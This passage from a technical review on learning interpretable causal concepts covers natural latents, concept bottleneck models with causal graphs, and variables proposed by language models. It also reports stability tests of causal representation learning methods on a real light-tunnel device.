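Moran and Aragam distinguish whether a person can interpret a variable from whether it corresponds to a meaningful concept. Knowing how the variable affects the data can help with interpretation. For example, if a variable affects a group of genes that share a biological function, we can name the variable after that function. Establishing that a variable corresponds to a meaningful concept is harder, because "meaningful" has no formal definition. Even "size" can refer to the dimensions of an object, the length of a file or the number of people in a city. Researchers therefore need information beyond the images or gene measurements, such as labels.

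Most people have no concepts for the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, even though those processes help to produce its picture. Everyone understands redness, and people have that concept because it is useful to them, although according to Marconato and colleagues redness is not causally related to the apple's appearance.

Redness summarises how an apple looks in a picture rather than producing that look, but it can still cause something else. If a pigeon pecks at red things, redness is the best description of what makes it peck. A method that searches for the hidden factors that produce the pictures could therefore miss redness, while one that groups pictures by their effect on the pigeon would find it.

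### Natural latents

Alignment compares a machine with a particular person. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask whether one reasoner can be sure that another can express a concept, even without knowing which concepts the other uses.

Alice and Bob both observe two things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and agree on how probable each combination is. Each explains the connection between them with a hidden variable, but they may use different ones. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

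- **Mediation.** Once we know Λ, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy.** We can work out Λ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda), \qquad \Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

Two photographs show the same car, which is either red or blue. A separate coin toss for each photograph decides whether it shows the car from the left or the right. Colour is a natural latent in this example because we can see it in each photograph and, once we know it, we can learn nothing more about one photograph from the other.

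The theorem is that if Bob's variable satisfies mediation, Alice can be certain that hers is a function of his exactly when hers is a natural latent. There is a short proof that being a natural latent is sufficient. Given the value of Bob's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent by mediation, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. But these are always equal, because both equal Alice's variable. Independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so Bob's value determines Alice's.

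For the other direction, Bob could use either whole photograph as his "hidden" variable. Either one satisfies mediation trivially, because once we know a photograph, we can learn nothing more about it from the other. Alice's variable can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if each photograph determines it, which is the redundancy condition. Alice's variable must also satisfy mediation, as a comment on the forum version of *Natural Latents* explains. Otherwise it could be a constant, which anyone can compute and which explains nothing.

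If two variables are both natural latents of the same observations, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information. This uniqueness result doesn't involve interventions or a true set of hidden variables.

The theorem also covers cases in which the conditions hold only approximately. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. The majority side of the first batch can almost always be inferred from the second, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about twice as much uncertainty about the first majority, or 0.12 bits. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair.

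The majority side is not a natural latent, because it doesn't explain everything that the two batches share. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent in examples like this, but the approximation can be rough. If we round the bias of a nearly fair coin to the nearest tenth, a batch of 1,000 flips usually reveals the rounded value. But biases of 0.46 and 0.54 both round to 0.5, so the proportions of heads in the two batches still have a correlation of about 0.8 given the rounded value. Rounding to the nearest hundredth makes the batches almost independent, but then 1,000 flips usually give the wrong value.

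The temperature of a gas is a better example. Any small region contains so many molecules that we can estimate the temperature very precisely from it, and regions that are far enough apart are nearly independent once we know the temperature.

### Where natural latents don't exist

An exact natural latent exists only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ have something exactly in common and are independent once we know what it is. Many real causes don't meet this condition. In the example with a regulator Z that affects both a gene B and a trait Y, Z explains the whole connection between B and Y, but Z can't be determined exactly from either one. Bob could explain the same connection with B itself as his variable, and Alice couldn't compute Z from B. If hundreds of genes all responded to Z, two large groups of them would each give a good estimate of Z, and Z would come closer to being a natural latent. So a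 variable can be a real cause without being a concept that every reasoner must have, and how close it comes to being one depends partly on what people measure.

The theorem also assumes that Bob makes the same predictions as Alice, explains the connection fully, and divides the observations into $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the same way. The last assumption brings back the problem of choosing variables. In the two-particle example, the positions are independent, so there is no connection between them for a hidden variable to explain. But if someone divides the same system into the mixtures C and D, which have a correlation of 0.8, there is a connection to explain. Agreeing on a division is easier when the parts are separate regions of a gas than when they are the tone and topic of a review.

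Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees less than alignment does. Alice's variable is a function of the variables in Bob's model, but that function may be complicated and may depend on all of them, so there may be no single variable in his model that she can name. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that Alice and Bob would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

They also give reasons to expect many minds to use natural latents where these exist. A natural latent contains the least information that fully explains a connection, which suits a system with limited capacity. It also contains the most information that each observation provides separately, which suits a system that can't rely on any single observation. The forum page *Natural Latents The Math* describes it as an open question which environments and reasoners produce many natural latents, so it is unclear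 how often this matters.

### Two users and one word

Marconato and colleagues define alignment relative to a particular person. An explanation that uses the word "intraepithelial" may be right for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. Alignment is harder when two people use the same word differently, as people often do even for common animals.

Suppose a radiologist uses "size" for the longest dimension of a growth, and a surgeon uses it for the volume. If every growth were a sphere, one variable could match both concepts, because volume rises whenever diameter does. But a block-shaped growth of 4 × 1 × 1 cm is longer than one of 3 × 3 × 3 cm, even though its volume is only 4 cubic centimetres and the other's is 27. One variable can't match both concepts here, because it would have to rank the first growth above the second for the radiologist and below it for the surgeon. The model needs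 two variables, and at least one of them needs a more specific name than "size".

Labels pooled from many people would hide this conflict. Marconato and colleagues suggest matching a particular user by training on general labels first and then adjusting the model with a few labels from that user. Estimating alignment when most of the user's labels are missing is still an open problem.

People often communicate successfully while meaning slightly different things, so a learned variable doesn't have to match a person's concept perfectly. Even a perfect match doesn't guarantee that communication succeeds, because the user may be inattentive or have too much information to take in.

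### A name that fits only ordinary data

Researchers often name learned variables by comparing them with labelled examples, without changing anything to see the effect. Suppose every red fruit in the labelled photographs is round, and no other fruit is. A variable that follows roundness will then match the label "red" perfectly. No number of similar photographs would reveal the mistake, but changing a fruit's colour while keeping its shape the same would.

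The dSprites test shows that interventions can also miss problems if they cover too narrow a range. Changing shape, size and rotation only in the centre of the picture wouldn't have revealed that the variables also respond to position.

Marconato and colleagues allow alignment to hold only over the cases that matter. If a model explains whether apples are ripe, its colour variable needs to be right about red apples but not about blue ones. This is reasonable as long as the variable's name includes the range of cases it covers. The dSprites variable could accurately be called "size, for shapes near the centre", but shortening this to "size" could lead people to apply it to shapes anywhere in the image. Rejecting unfamiliar images, as GlanceNet does, enforces the limit automatically. This keeps users from relying on the name where it doesn't apply, but leaves them without an answer in unusual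 cases, where they may need one most.

### Teaching the user or constraining the machine

A machine may also learn a useful variable that nobody has a word for. Its developers can restrict it to the user's vocabulary, leave the variable unnamed, or teach the user a new concept.

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that strictly limiting leakage harms performance too much. A list of concepts is complete for a task if, once the concepts are known, the image gives no further information about the answer. Real lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a later task will need. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles will do badly if "scales" isn't on the list. In tests with photographs of birds, removing concepts harmed the performance of models that limit leakage more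 than that of models that allow more of it.

Espinosa Zarlenga therefore defends what the paper calls benign leakage, where variables carry extra information that helps with the task. A common objection is that such a model may respond unpredictably when a user corrects one of its concepts. For instance, if a radiologist tells the model that an X-ray shows bone spurs, the correction could overwrite hidden information the model was using. The proposed remedy is to train the model to answer well when it receives the correct values of all the concepts. Another objection is that users can no longer reconstruct the model's reasoning from the concepts they see. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts has this drawback with or without leakage.

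There is a strong case for using additional information, but it doesn't have to go in a variable called "fur". The definition of alignment allows a developer to put it in a separate, unnamed variable. Espinosa Zarlenga counts this side channel as a form of leakage too, but if the answer depends heavily on the unnamed variable, the user can see that the named concepts explain only part of the answer. When the information is hidden in "fur", the explanation is wrong but looks complete.

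Teaching the user avoids both the loss of accuracy and the unexplained remainder, but takes time and effort. Lien and Cheng's experiments suggest that it is feasible in simple cases, since many students learned an unfamiliar category from examples in a single session. The cholesterol example shows why teaching can be worthwhile. If doctors knew only total cholesterol, a machine restricted to their vocabulary would have to report a variable whose effect on heart disease depends on how someone changes it. Learning to distinguish LDL from HDL would help doctors choose treatments in a way that a closer match to total cholesterol could not.

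A new concept is most worth teaching when interventions on it have predictable effects and people will use it repeatedly. It also helps if several kinds of evidence reveal its value in a given case, because users can then check that value without relying on the machine. A cardiologist who will use the concept every week has good reason to learn it, but a patient who wants to understand one decision is usually better served by an explanation in familiar words that states clearly how much of the decision it leaves out.

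## Methods that learn concepts and their causal relations together

People can contribute to a learned causal model at different stages. They can supply the concepts before training, name the variables afterwards, choose datasets that isolate the properties they care about, or edit a list of variables that a language model proposed. The stage affects which variables the method ends up with and what anyone can prove about them.

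### Adding a graph to a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts and computes its answer only from them. Its developers choose the variables when they write the list, and they need images with a label for every concept. If the trained model gets a concept wrong, a user can correct that concept, and the model then recomputes its answer.

In the standard design, each concept has an arrow to the answer and no arrows to other concepts. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can mislead people. If a diagnosis of lung cancer uses both "smoker" and "cough", someone might conclude that coughing less would reduce the risk of cancer. Correcting one concept also doesn't update the others, so a user who changes "smoke" to "yes" still has to correct "fire" separately.

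Their own model has a causal graph among the concepts. An encoder network turns the image into a separate list of numbers $u_i$ for each concept. Concepts that have no causes in the graph depend only on these numbers. The model computes every other concept from its direct causes:

$$v_i = \sum_{j \in PA_i} \theta_{ij}(u_i)\, v_j$$

Another network computes the weights θ from $u_i$, so the weights differ between images. For any one image, a user can read the equation as a weighted sum. Training adjusts all the networks together to maximize the probability of the concept labels.

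Suppose smoking can cause bronchitis, and bronchitis can cause breathlessness. We use fixed probabilities instead of weights to keep the arithmetic simple. Bronchitis has a probability of 0.6 in smokers and 0.2 in others, and breathlessness has a probability of 0.8 with bronchitis and 0.1 without it. The model estimates from a patient's X-ray that the probability that the patient smokes is 0.3.

| Correction by the user | Smoker | Bronchitis | Breathless |
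|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Smoker: yes | 1 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Bronchitis: yes | 0.30 | 1 | 0.80 |

In a standard bottleneck, the first correction would have left bronchitis at 0.32.

The last row is questionable. A doctor's report that the patient has bronchitis is evidence that the patient smokes, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of smoking from 0.30 to 0.56. Leaving it at 0.30 would be right if someone had *given* the patient bronchitis, just as setting gene B differs from observing it. A user who corrects a mistake is normally reporting an observation, but De Felice and colleagues treat the correction as an intervention. In their tests, the model gained more accuracy from fewer corrections than competing models did. But they corrected concepts from the top of the graph downwards and measured accuracy further down, where this weakness wouldn't show.

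Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds on, represent the correlations between concepts with a normal distribution. When a user corrects a concept, these models condition on the corrected value, so the correction can also change the estimates of that concept's causes. This suits a user reporting an observation, provided the correlations still hold in new cases. *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) keeps the causal graph but compiles it into a structure that calculates the effects of a correction exactly, instead of training networks to approximate them.

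### From coloured digits to a graph

De Felice and colleagues also automate the choice of concepts and arrows. In a small example, the task is to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the images show every odd digit in green and every even digit in red.

1. A language model lists properties that might matter, such as the number and its colour. A filter removes any that are too long, too similar to one another or absent from the images.
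2. CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, compares each image with the name of each concept. This turns the images into a table, with rows such as "3, green, odd" and "8, red, even".
3. A causal discovery algorithm looks for the graphs that fit the table. Suppose it connects number with parity and parity with colour, but can't tell which way the arrows point.
4. A language model receives relevant passages from a collection of documents and judges each undirected connection. It answers ten times, and the most frequent answer counts. It points the first arrow from number to parity and deletes the second connection.
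5. The encoder and the equations learn from the images, the table and the graph.

Now suppose the colours switch, so that even digits are green. A standard bottleneck might have learned to score a digit as −2, plus 2 if the number is odd, plus 2 if it is green, and to answer "odd" when the total is positive. This rule gave the right answer for every training image. For a green 4 that the encoder misreads as a 9, the score is 2. If a user corrects the number to 4, the score falls only to 0, the cutoff, because green still counts towards "odd". With the graph from step 4, parity depends only on the number, so the same correction changes the answer to "even".

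De Felice and colleagues ran this test on digits whose concepts already had labels, so they needed only the last three steps. Before any corrections, every model, including theirs, failed on the switched colours. The researchers then used the true labels to simulate users correcting the number. With these corrections, their model was right about 90% of the time, the largest improvement of any model tested.

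The deleted connection between parity and colour was real in the training images, because the researchers had chosen each digit's colour by its parity. The language model supplied a graph for digits in general, where colour is arbitrary. That graph is the one needed to classify new digits, but it would be the wrong one for explaining how the training images were made.

The researchers counted wrong arrows, including those a method missed, using simulated data from five published causal networks. The networks cover lung disease, proteins in cells, car insurance, patient monitoring and severe weather.

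| Network | True arrows | Wrong, standard bottleneck | Wrong, data only | Wrong, data and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patients) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (weather) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

Most of the improvement comes from ordinary causal discovery. The language model helped a lot on the protein network but not at all on the weather network. These networks are standard benchmarks, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of some of them. The experiment also started with the right variables, so it tests only how well the method finds the causal relations between them.

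No theorem guarantees that the resulting graph is correct, and De Felice and colleagues don't claim to recover the true mechanisms. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) points out that designing a reasonable causal model over concepts usually takes detailed knowledge of the subject, and that no automated check can establish whether the model is reliable.

A graph makes some claims about the model's reasoning easy to test. In an invented hiring task with photographs of faces, attractiveness affected whether an applicant counted as qualified, which affected whether the applicant should be hired. When the researchers fixed "qualified", changing "attractive" no longer affected the decision in their model. In a standard bottleneck, the effect was 12.3% before they fixed "qualified" and 21.9% afterwards. However, their model's result applies only to the named variable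 "attractive". The model computes the weights in its equations from the image, so an applicant's appearance could still influence the decision through them.

### When the list of concepts leaves out a cause

Choosing the list of concepts settles which valid decomposition the model uses, before training begins. The graph for the weather stations has an arrow if the list contains "altitude" and "temperature", but not if it contains "altitude" and "anomaly". Either list could give accurate predictions, so the user can't tell from accuracy which one suits their interventions.

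A missing concept can cause more trouble. De Felice and colleagues removed some concepts from the lung disease network and measured how well different models predicted breathlessness. A standard bottleneck's accuracy fell from about 71% to 56%, while their model's stayed at about 71%, the same as a network with no concepts. Their model's image-dependent weights can carry information about the missing concepts, so the named concepts no longer account for all of the prediction. The graph may also be wrong, since the search algorithm they use doesn't allow for hidden common causes. In the gene example, leaving the regulator Z off the list could produce an arrow between gene B and the trait.

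*Measuring What Matters* tests missing concepts with pictures of two kinds of invented robot, Glorps and Drents. A robot's kind depends on several body features, including whether its feet are pointy or flat. Feet come in ten subtypes, but only six appear in the training pictures. One model learned the concept "foot shape", and another learned a separate concept for each of the six subtypes an annotator would have seen.

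With every concept corrected, the first model classified 92% of test robots correctly, compared with 88% for an ordinary network and about 86% for the second model. The second model classified 92% of robots with familiar feet correctly, but only 77% of those with unfamiliar feet, which made up 40% of the test robots. For these robots, all six foot concepts were already correctly marked "no", and the list had no concept for the feet the user could see, so the user could not correct the model.

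Three other designs let extra information from the image bypass the named concepts, but none of them beat the ordinary network with this list either. One of them did encode the missing foot shape, but in a form that a model trained on familiar robots couldn't reliably use. A simple predictor trained on the robots with unfamiliar feet could recover the shape 99% of the time, while one trained on familiar feet was right only 30% to 90% of the time on unfamiliar ones. This gap between training and test robots probably explains why the result differs from the breathlessness result, where the test cases resembled the training cases.

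### Learning the variables first and naming them later

Writing a complete list of concepts and labelling thousands of images with them takes a lot of work. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) starts with unlabelled data instead. A causal representation learning method first learns the variables, under the kind of assumptions that identifiability theorems require. A person then labels a few examples with familiar concepts, and an algorithm uses those labels to match the learned variables to the concepts.

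The algorithm fits a formula for each concept that may use all the learned variables, with a penalty for each variable included. It measures how heavily each formula relies on each variable, then chooses the one-to-one matching of concepts to variables with the largest total reliance. This can match a concept to a variable other than the one its formula relies on most. Suppose the formula for "size" has weights of 0.9 on the first variable and 0.8 on the second, while the formula for "brightness" has weights of 0.85 and 0.1. Both formulas rely most on the first variable. Matching it to "brightness" gives a total of 1.65, while matching it to "size" gives only 1.0, so the second variable is named "size".

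The guarantee assumes that the first stage has worked perfectly, leaving only the order and scale of the variables unknown. It also assumes that each concept corresponds to one true causal variable, though an extension allows groups of variables. If the formulas are linear in p chosen features of each variable, the following number of labelled examples is enough:

$$n \ge \frac{64\,c^2\sigma^2\left(p + \sqrt{8p\log(d/\delta)} + 8\log(d/\delta)\right)}{E^2}$$

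Here d is the number of variables, σ is the noise in the labels, E is the largest acceptable error in the weights and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The factor c is 1 for uncorrelated variables and grows as the variables become more correlated. Matching a concept correctly requires E to be at most half the true weight.

Suppose there are ten uncorrelated variables, each true weight is 1, the noise is 0.1, and p = 1. For a 95% chance of matching everything correctly, the formula requires about 128 labelled examples. With 100 variables it requires about 180, because the number of variables enters only through a logarithm. Correlations increase the requirement much more. If the learned variables may have correlations of up to 0.036, ten variables require about 2,500 examples, and above about 0.07 the theorem doesn't apply. Causally related variables often have far higher correlations,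 such as the 0.71 between the regulator and gene B.

In practice, the method works with more correlation than the theorem allows. One test used computer-generated images of objects that varied in position, rotation, shape, colour and lighting. The figures are the share of concepts that each method matched with the wrong variable.

| Labelled examples | Fokkema and colleagues, linear | Neural network | Rank correlation |
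|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 37% | 65% |
| 20 | 34% | 11% | 47% |
| 100 | 3% | 0% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The neural network made fewer mistakes here, but it took about 100 times as much computing time and has no guarantee.

A learned variable can be correctly matched to a concept and still represent it poorly. In another test, on simulated time series, Fokkema and colleagues applied their linear method to variables from two representation learners. With 10,000 labels, it matched every concept correctly for both. But the matched variables explained 77% of the variation in the concepts for one learner and only 28% for the other. Labels can show which learned variable is closest to "size", but they can't make up for variables that were learned poorly in the first stage.

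The first stage therefore determines the variables, and the person only names them. If it learned altitude and temperature from the weather stations, a climatologist who supplied labels for the anomaly would get a formula that used both. The one-to-one matching would then give the name "anomaly" to only one of them. Checking the full formula before accepting the match would reveal the problem. A concept missing from the person's list does less damage here than in a bottleneck, because its variable stays unnamed but can remain in the causal graph.

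Naming a variable doesn't always require labels. For example, a biologist can sometimes name one after the genes it affects. This is easier if some genes are "anchor features", Moran and Aragam's term for measurements that depend on only one hidden variable. In some linear models, an algorithm can find anchor features from the covariances alone.

### Recovering only the concepts someone asks for

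A photograph may depend on hundreds of hidden variables, of which a user cares about five. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, ask what it takes to recover just those five. They assume that some representation z of the data exists in which each simple concept is a direction. An image's value for the concept is then

$$s = \langle a, z\rangle = a_1z_1 + a_2z_2 + \dots$$

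where a is the direction. If the concept is redness, all images with the same s are equally red, whatever else they show. A more complex concept, such as "small and dark red", combines several directions. The representation doesn't have to be the true process that generated the images.

The person's contribution is to filter the data. Starting from a large collection of images, they might select those with a redness of roughly b. People judge redness imperfectly, so the theory gives their judgements normal noise with variance σ². Comparing how common an image is in the filtered and original collections gives

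$$\log\frac{p_b(x)}{p(x)} = -\frac{(s-b)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

As in the theorems about interventions, the unknown mixing function cancels. But one filtered collection isn't enough, because if b = 3, images with a redness of 1 and 5 give the same log ratio. Suppose we add a second collection with b = 1, and let σ = 1. Subtracting the second log ratio from the first leaves 2s plus a constant, which determines the redness of every image apart from scale and starting point.

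So one concept takes three collections, counting the unfiltered one. Rajendran and colleagues prove that n simple concepts typically take n + 2, however many other variables affect the images. Five concepts in a representation with 1,000 dimensions would typically take seven collections, while methods that recover the whole representation would need about 1,000. The filters have to be varied enough, and for any two concepts, some collection must be filtered by the first but not the second. The method doesn't require information about which concepts each collection was filtered by.

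They tested this on simulated data by training a network to tell each filtered collection from the original. With four concepts in an eight-dimensional representation and a non-linear mixing function, the learned variables together explained 94% of the variation in the true concepts. The average correlation between each concept and its own learned variable was 0.87, which suggests that some mixing remained. They didn't compare the method with others because existing ones don't fit the setting.

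In a further experiment, the researchers tried to make a language model more truthful. They used pairs of true and false answers to find a direction for truth inside the model, and adjusted the direction to suit each question. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, compared with 28.8% for the best existing version of the technique. The adjustment also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The researchers assumed from earlier work that truth is a direction in the model, so the result is evidence that the idea can be useful but doesn't test the theorem.

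The user settles the choice of variables by choosing the filters. Altitude, temperature and the anomaly are all directions in the same representation of the weather stations. Someone who filters the stations by temperature can recover temperature, and someone who filters by anomaly can recover the anomaly. (The theorem doesn't cover recovering all three at once, because each is a combination of the other two.)

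However, this method doesn't recover the causal arrows between concepts. Filtering for red apples also selects more ripe ones, whereas intervening on their colour wouldn't change how ripe they are. Someone could run a causal discovery algorithm on the recovered values, but a concept that nobody filtered for, such as the regulator that affects both gene B and the trait, might be a hidden common cause.

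Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, put this kind of method and several others into one framework. An attribute, such as a filter, a drug or a hospital, determines a "modulator". The modulator sets the distribution of the hidden concepts, and the concepts produce the data. The central quantity compares an attribute a with a baseline $a_0$:

$$\log p(c \mid a) - \log p(c \mid a_0)$$

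The log ratio for redness is one example. Yi and colleagues show that if two models produce the same data for every observed attribute, some translation between their concepts preserves these differences. The concepts are identifiable if the model's assumptions allow only harmless translations.

The same differences determine whether the model can predict the results of a new attribute. Suppose one drug raises the mean of a normally distributed concept by 0.8, another raises it by 0.5, and nobody has tried them together. If each drug contributes to the modulator separately, the two together must raise the mean by 1.3. Without that assumption, two models could make the same predictions for each drug alone but different predictions for the combination. We can't test the assumption using only data on the separate drugs. The framework also doesn't guarantee that a person would recognise its hidden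 concepts.

### Letting a language model propose the variables

A shop with thousands of product reviews and ratings may want to know what affects the ratings without having any list of concepts to start from. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, use a language model to suggest the list, but leave most of the causal reasoning to statistical algorithms:

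1. The language model reads some reviews and suggests factors that might matter, such as sweetness or size for apples.
2. It reads every review and records a value for each factor.
3. A causal discovery algorithm analyses the resulting table.
4. The method picks out reviews whose ratings the current factors explain poorly. The language model reads these and suggests more factors.

The first version of the method looks for a set of factors such that no other factor would help predict the rating. A later version also looks for factors that help determine the direction of arrows, because a variable can do this without improving the prediction. Liu and colleagues prove that this version recovers as much of the graph as such data allow, provided the final list contains the necessary variables. Whether it does depends on which factors the language model proposes and on what the reviews mention.

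Errors in the second step can also create false connections. Suppose half of all apples are ripe. Ripe apples are sweet 90% of the time and soft 90% of the time. For unripe apples, both figures are 10%. Once we know whether an apple is ripe, its sweetness gives no information about its softness. But if the language model mislabels ripeness in 20% of reviews, then among the apples it labels ripe, 88% of the sweet ones are soft, compared with 35% of those that aren't sweet. An algorithm that treated these labels as correct would connect sweetness directly to softness.

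Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to images with text in *Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models*. When they adapted the earlier method to pictures and reviews of apples, it found obvious factors such as taste, aroma and defects, but missed nutrition. Their method therefore shows the language model pairs of examples that differ as much as possible, or whose picture and text seem to conflict. The model then merges similar factors and fills in the table. The causal discovery algorithm they use allows for hidden common causes.

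When the data leave an arrow's direction uncertain, Li and colleagues use the language model to predict how changing one factor would affect the others and to generate a matching picture and review. They add the examples that pass checks for plausibility and consistency to the real data. This can settle the direction of more arrows, but the added examples come from the language model's predictions about cause and effect, not from new observations. If it wrongly predicts that size affects sweetness, the examples will support that mistake.

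*IRIS* (2025) requires even less input. A user names a few variables, and the system searches the web for relevant documents, extracts values from them into a table and suggests further variables. This could be useful when no dataset exists. But each row of the table describes a document, and how often two things appear together in documents may differ from how often they occur together in the world.

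The robot experiments in *Measuring What Matters* give a rough idea of how much is lost by automating the concepts. The figures are for a simple bottleneck, before any corrections and after a user has corrected every concept perfectly.

| Source of the concepts | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts with true labels | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Annotator's concepts with true labels | 77.6% | 85.7% |
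| Annotator's concepts, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |

In the last two rows, correct information made the answers worse because of leakage. Rounding the model's own concept probabilities to "yes" or "no" caused a similar drop, so the model must have been using information in the exact probabilities. De Felice and colleagues report better results for chest X-rays, using concepts that were chosen and labelled automatically. Their model detected collapsed lungs with 80.5% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for an ordinary network. But the images had no true concept labels, so this accuracy doesn't show whether the concepts' names were right.

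A language model tends to propose variables that people have already written about. These are easy to recognise, but they can be poor concepts. If doctors' notes mention only total cholesterol, the model will probably suggest total cholesterol. The fourth step of Liu and colleagues' procedure might at least expose the problem, because heart disease would be hard to predict among patients with medium total cholesterol. The model could then suggest LDL, if anything in the notes or its training pointed to it.

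### Merging, splitting and renaming

Users can also improve a list of variables by editing it. An interactive method would show them each variable with examples and let them rename, merge or split variables. It would then relabel the affected data and estimate the causal relations again.

Renaming a variable doesn't change the mathematics, but it changes what people expect the variable to do, so the new name has to pass the same tests as the old one. Merging is a coarsening, and is safe only if the merged values have the same effects on everything the user cares about. In the method by Li and colleagues, the language model instead merges factors because they are similar. HDL and LDL, for example, have similar names and descriptions, but merging them would combine a cause of heart disease with something that prevents it. Splitting restores distinctions, but it requires new labels and can go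 too far.

The robot experiment illustrates the value of a good merge. No user merged anything, but the experiment compared a model that used six separate foot subtypes with one that used "foot shape", which a user could create by combining the pointy subtypes into one value and the flat ones into another. This merge is safe because the subtypes within each group have the same effect on the kind of robot. Unfamiliar feet also fit one of the merged values, which is why the model with "foot shape" was right about 91% of the robots that had them, compared with 77% for the model with separate subtypes.

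Users can edit arrows as well as variables, and their edits to arrows may be wrong. Having knees makes a robot less likely to be of one kind, but a developer could plausibly assume that knees don't have this effect, since both kinds can have them and the model detects them no better than chance. *Measuring What Matters* imposed a rule based on this assumption, in effect removing the arrow from knees to the robot's kind. The model was then more accurate before any concepts were corrected, because it no longer relied on one it couldn't detect. But correcting every concept improved its accuracy by only 1 or 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 without the rule. A test of accuracy alone would have favoured the edit, even though it removed a real cause that users could see.

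Corrections also help less when the user makes mistakes. In the same experiments, a simulated expert answered 80% of questions about each concept correctly. With the true list of concepts, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 88.6% when the expert could correct at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% when it corrected all of them. A language model was also right about 80% of the time overall, but its corrections helped far less because its errors were concentrated on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. Over both lists with true labels, the language model achieved 11% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, while the expert achieved 42%.

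In an interactive method, the user's purpose determines which decomposition to keep, and data can show whether a particular merge or arrow is sound for that purpose. Data can also help the user notice a missing concept. If answers are still wrong after someone has carefully corrected every concept, the user can look for what the remaining errors have in common. For the robots, many of those errors would involve feet that match none of the six descriptions.

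## Stability and scale on real data

To test methods that have identifiability proofs, researchers usually simulate data that satisfies the proofs' assumptions. With real data, they rarely know the true variables, but they can always check whether a method keeps giving the same answer.

### Three kinds of stability

A method is repeatable if training it again on the same data, from a different random starting point, gives the same variables. To measure this, we can match each variable from one run with a variable from the other so that the correlations are as strong as possible overall, then average them. This average can be low even when both runs have worked. Suppose one run's variables are the positions of the two particles, and the other's are the sum and difference of those positions. The average correlation is then only 0.71, although we can compute either set exactly from the other.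 We can check for such cases by predicting each variable in one run from all the variables in the other. If this works in both directions, the runs contain the same information; otherwise, at least one of them has probably lost some.

Variables are stable across environments if a value means the same thing in a new hospital or country as in the old one. To test this, researchers can train a separate model in each place, run both models on the same records, and compare the results as before. If they can intervene, they can also check whether an action still changes the same variable.

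A variable should also keep its meaning for its users over time. A variable called "tone" may keep the same formula for years while people's ideas of rudeness change. Researchers could ask the same users, several months apart, to judge some examples and predict what a change in the variable would do. Repeating some of the old examples would help separate changes in the users from changes in the data. None of the studies below ran such a test.

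Stable variables can still be poor ones. Principal component analysis gives the same components every time, including the sum of height and exam marks.

### A light tunnel with five known causes

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods on a real device whose causal variables they controlled. A light source shines through two rotating polarising filters towards a camera. The five variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The researchers sampled these settings from a causal model they had designed, so they also knew which variables affected which.

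The problem looks easy. Brightness affects the pixels almost linearly, and the filters dim the light by a factor that depends on the angle between them:

$$\cos^2(\theta_1-\theta_2)+\beta_0$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the small amount of light that gets through even when the filters are crossed. Reflections from the frames reveal each filter's own position. A network trained on images labeled with the true settings could recover all five settings from new images, so the images contained the necessary information.

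The first method compares environments with interventions on different variables. It received 10,000 images without interventions and 10,000 for an intervention on each setting. The average correlation between learned and true variables was 0.285, and the graph had 7.6 errors on average, although five variables form only ten pairs. Five training runs gave very different graphs. On simulated images made from the same settings, the correlation was 0.891 and every run made two errors. The likely cause is noise, since the real light source flickers and the camera adds errors, while the method's code assumes that the same settings always produce the same image.

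The second method looks for what different sensors have in common. It recovered the colours from the camera and the light sensors, but not the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, even though the angle sensors are almost perfectly accurate. The part of the network that processed the images failed to extract the angles, although the same architecture could do so when trained with the correct angles. The method did no better on simulated images, so noise doesn't explain the failure.

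The third method, CITRIS, learns from sequences labeled with the variable that someone intervened on at each step. On average, its variables explained only 9% of the variation in the matching settings, and 12% on simulated images. Gamella and colleagues couldn't determine why. They left out a step that the method's designers used to choose between trained models, because it requires the true variables, which someone with a real problem wouldn't have.

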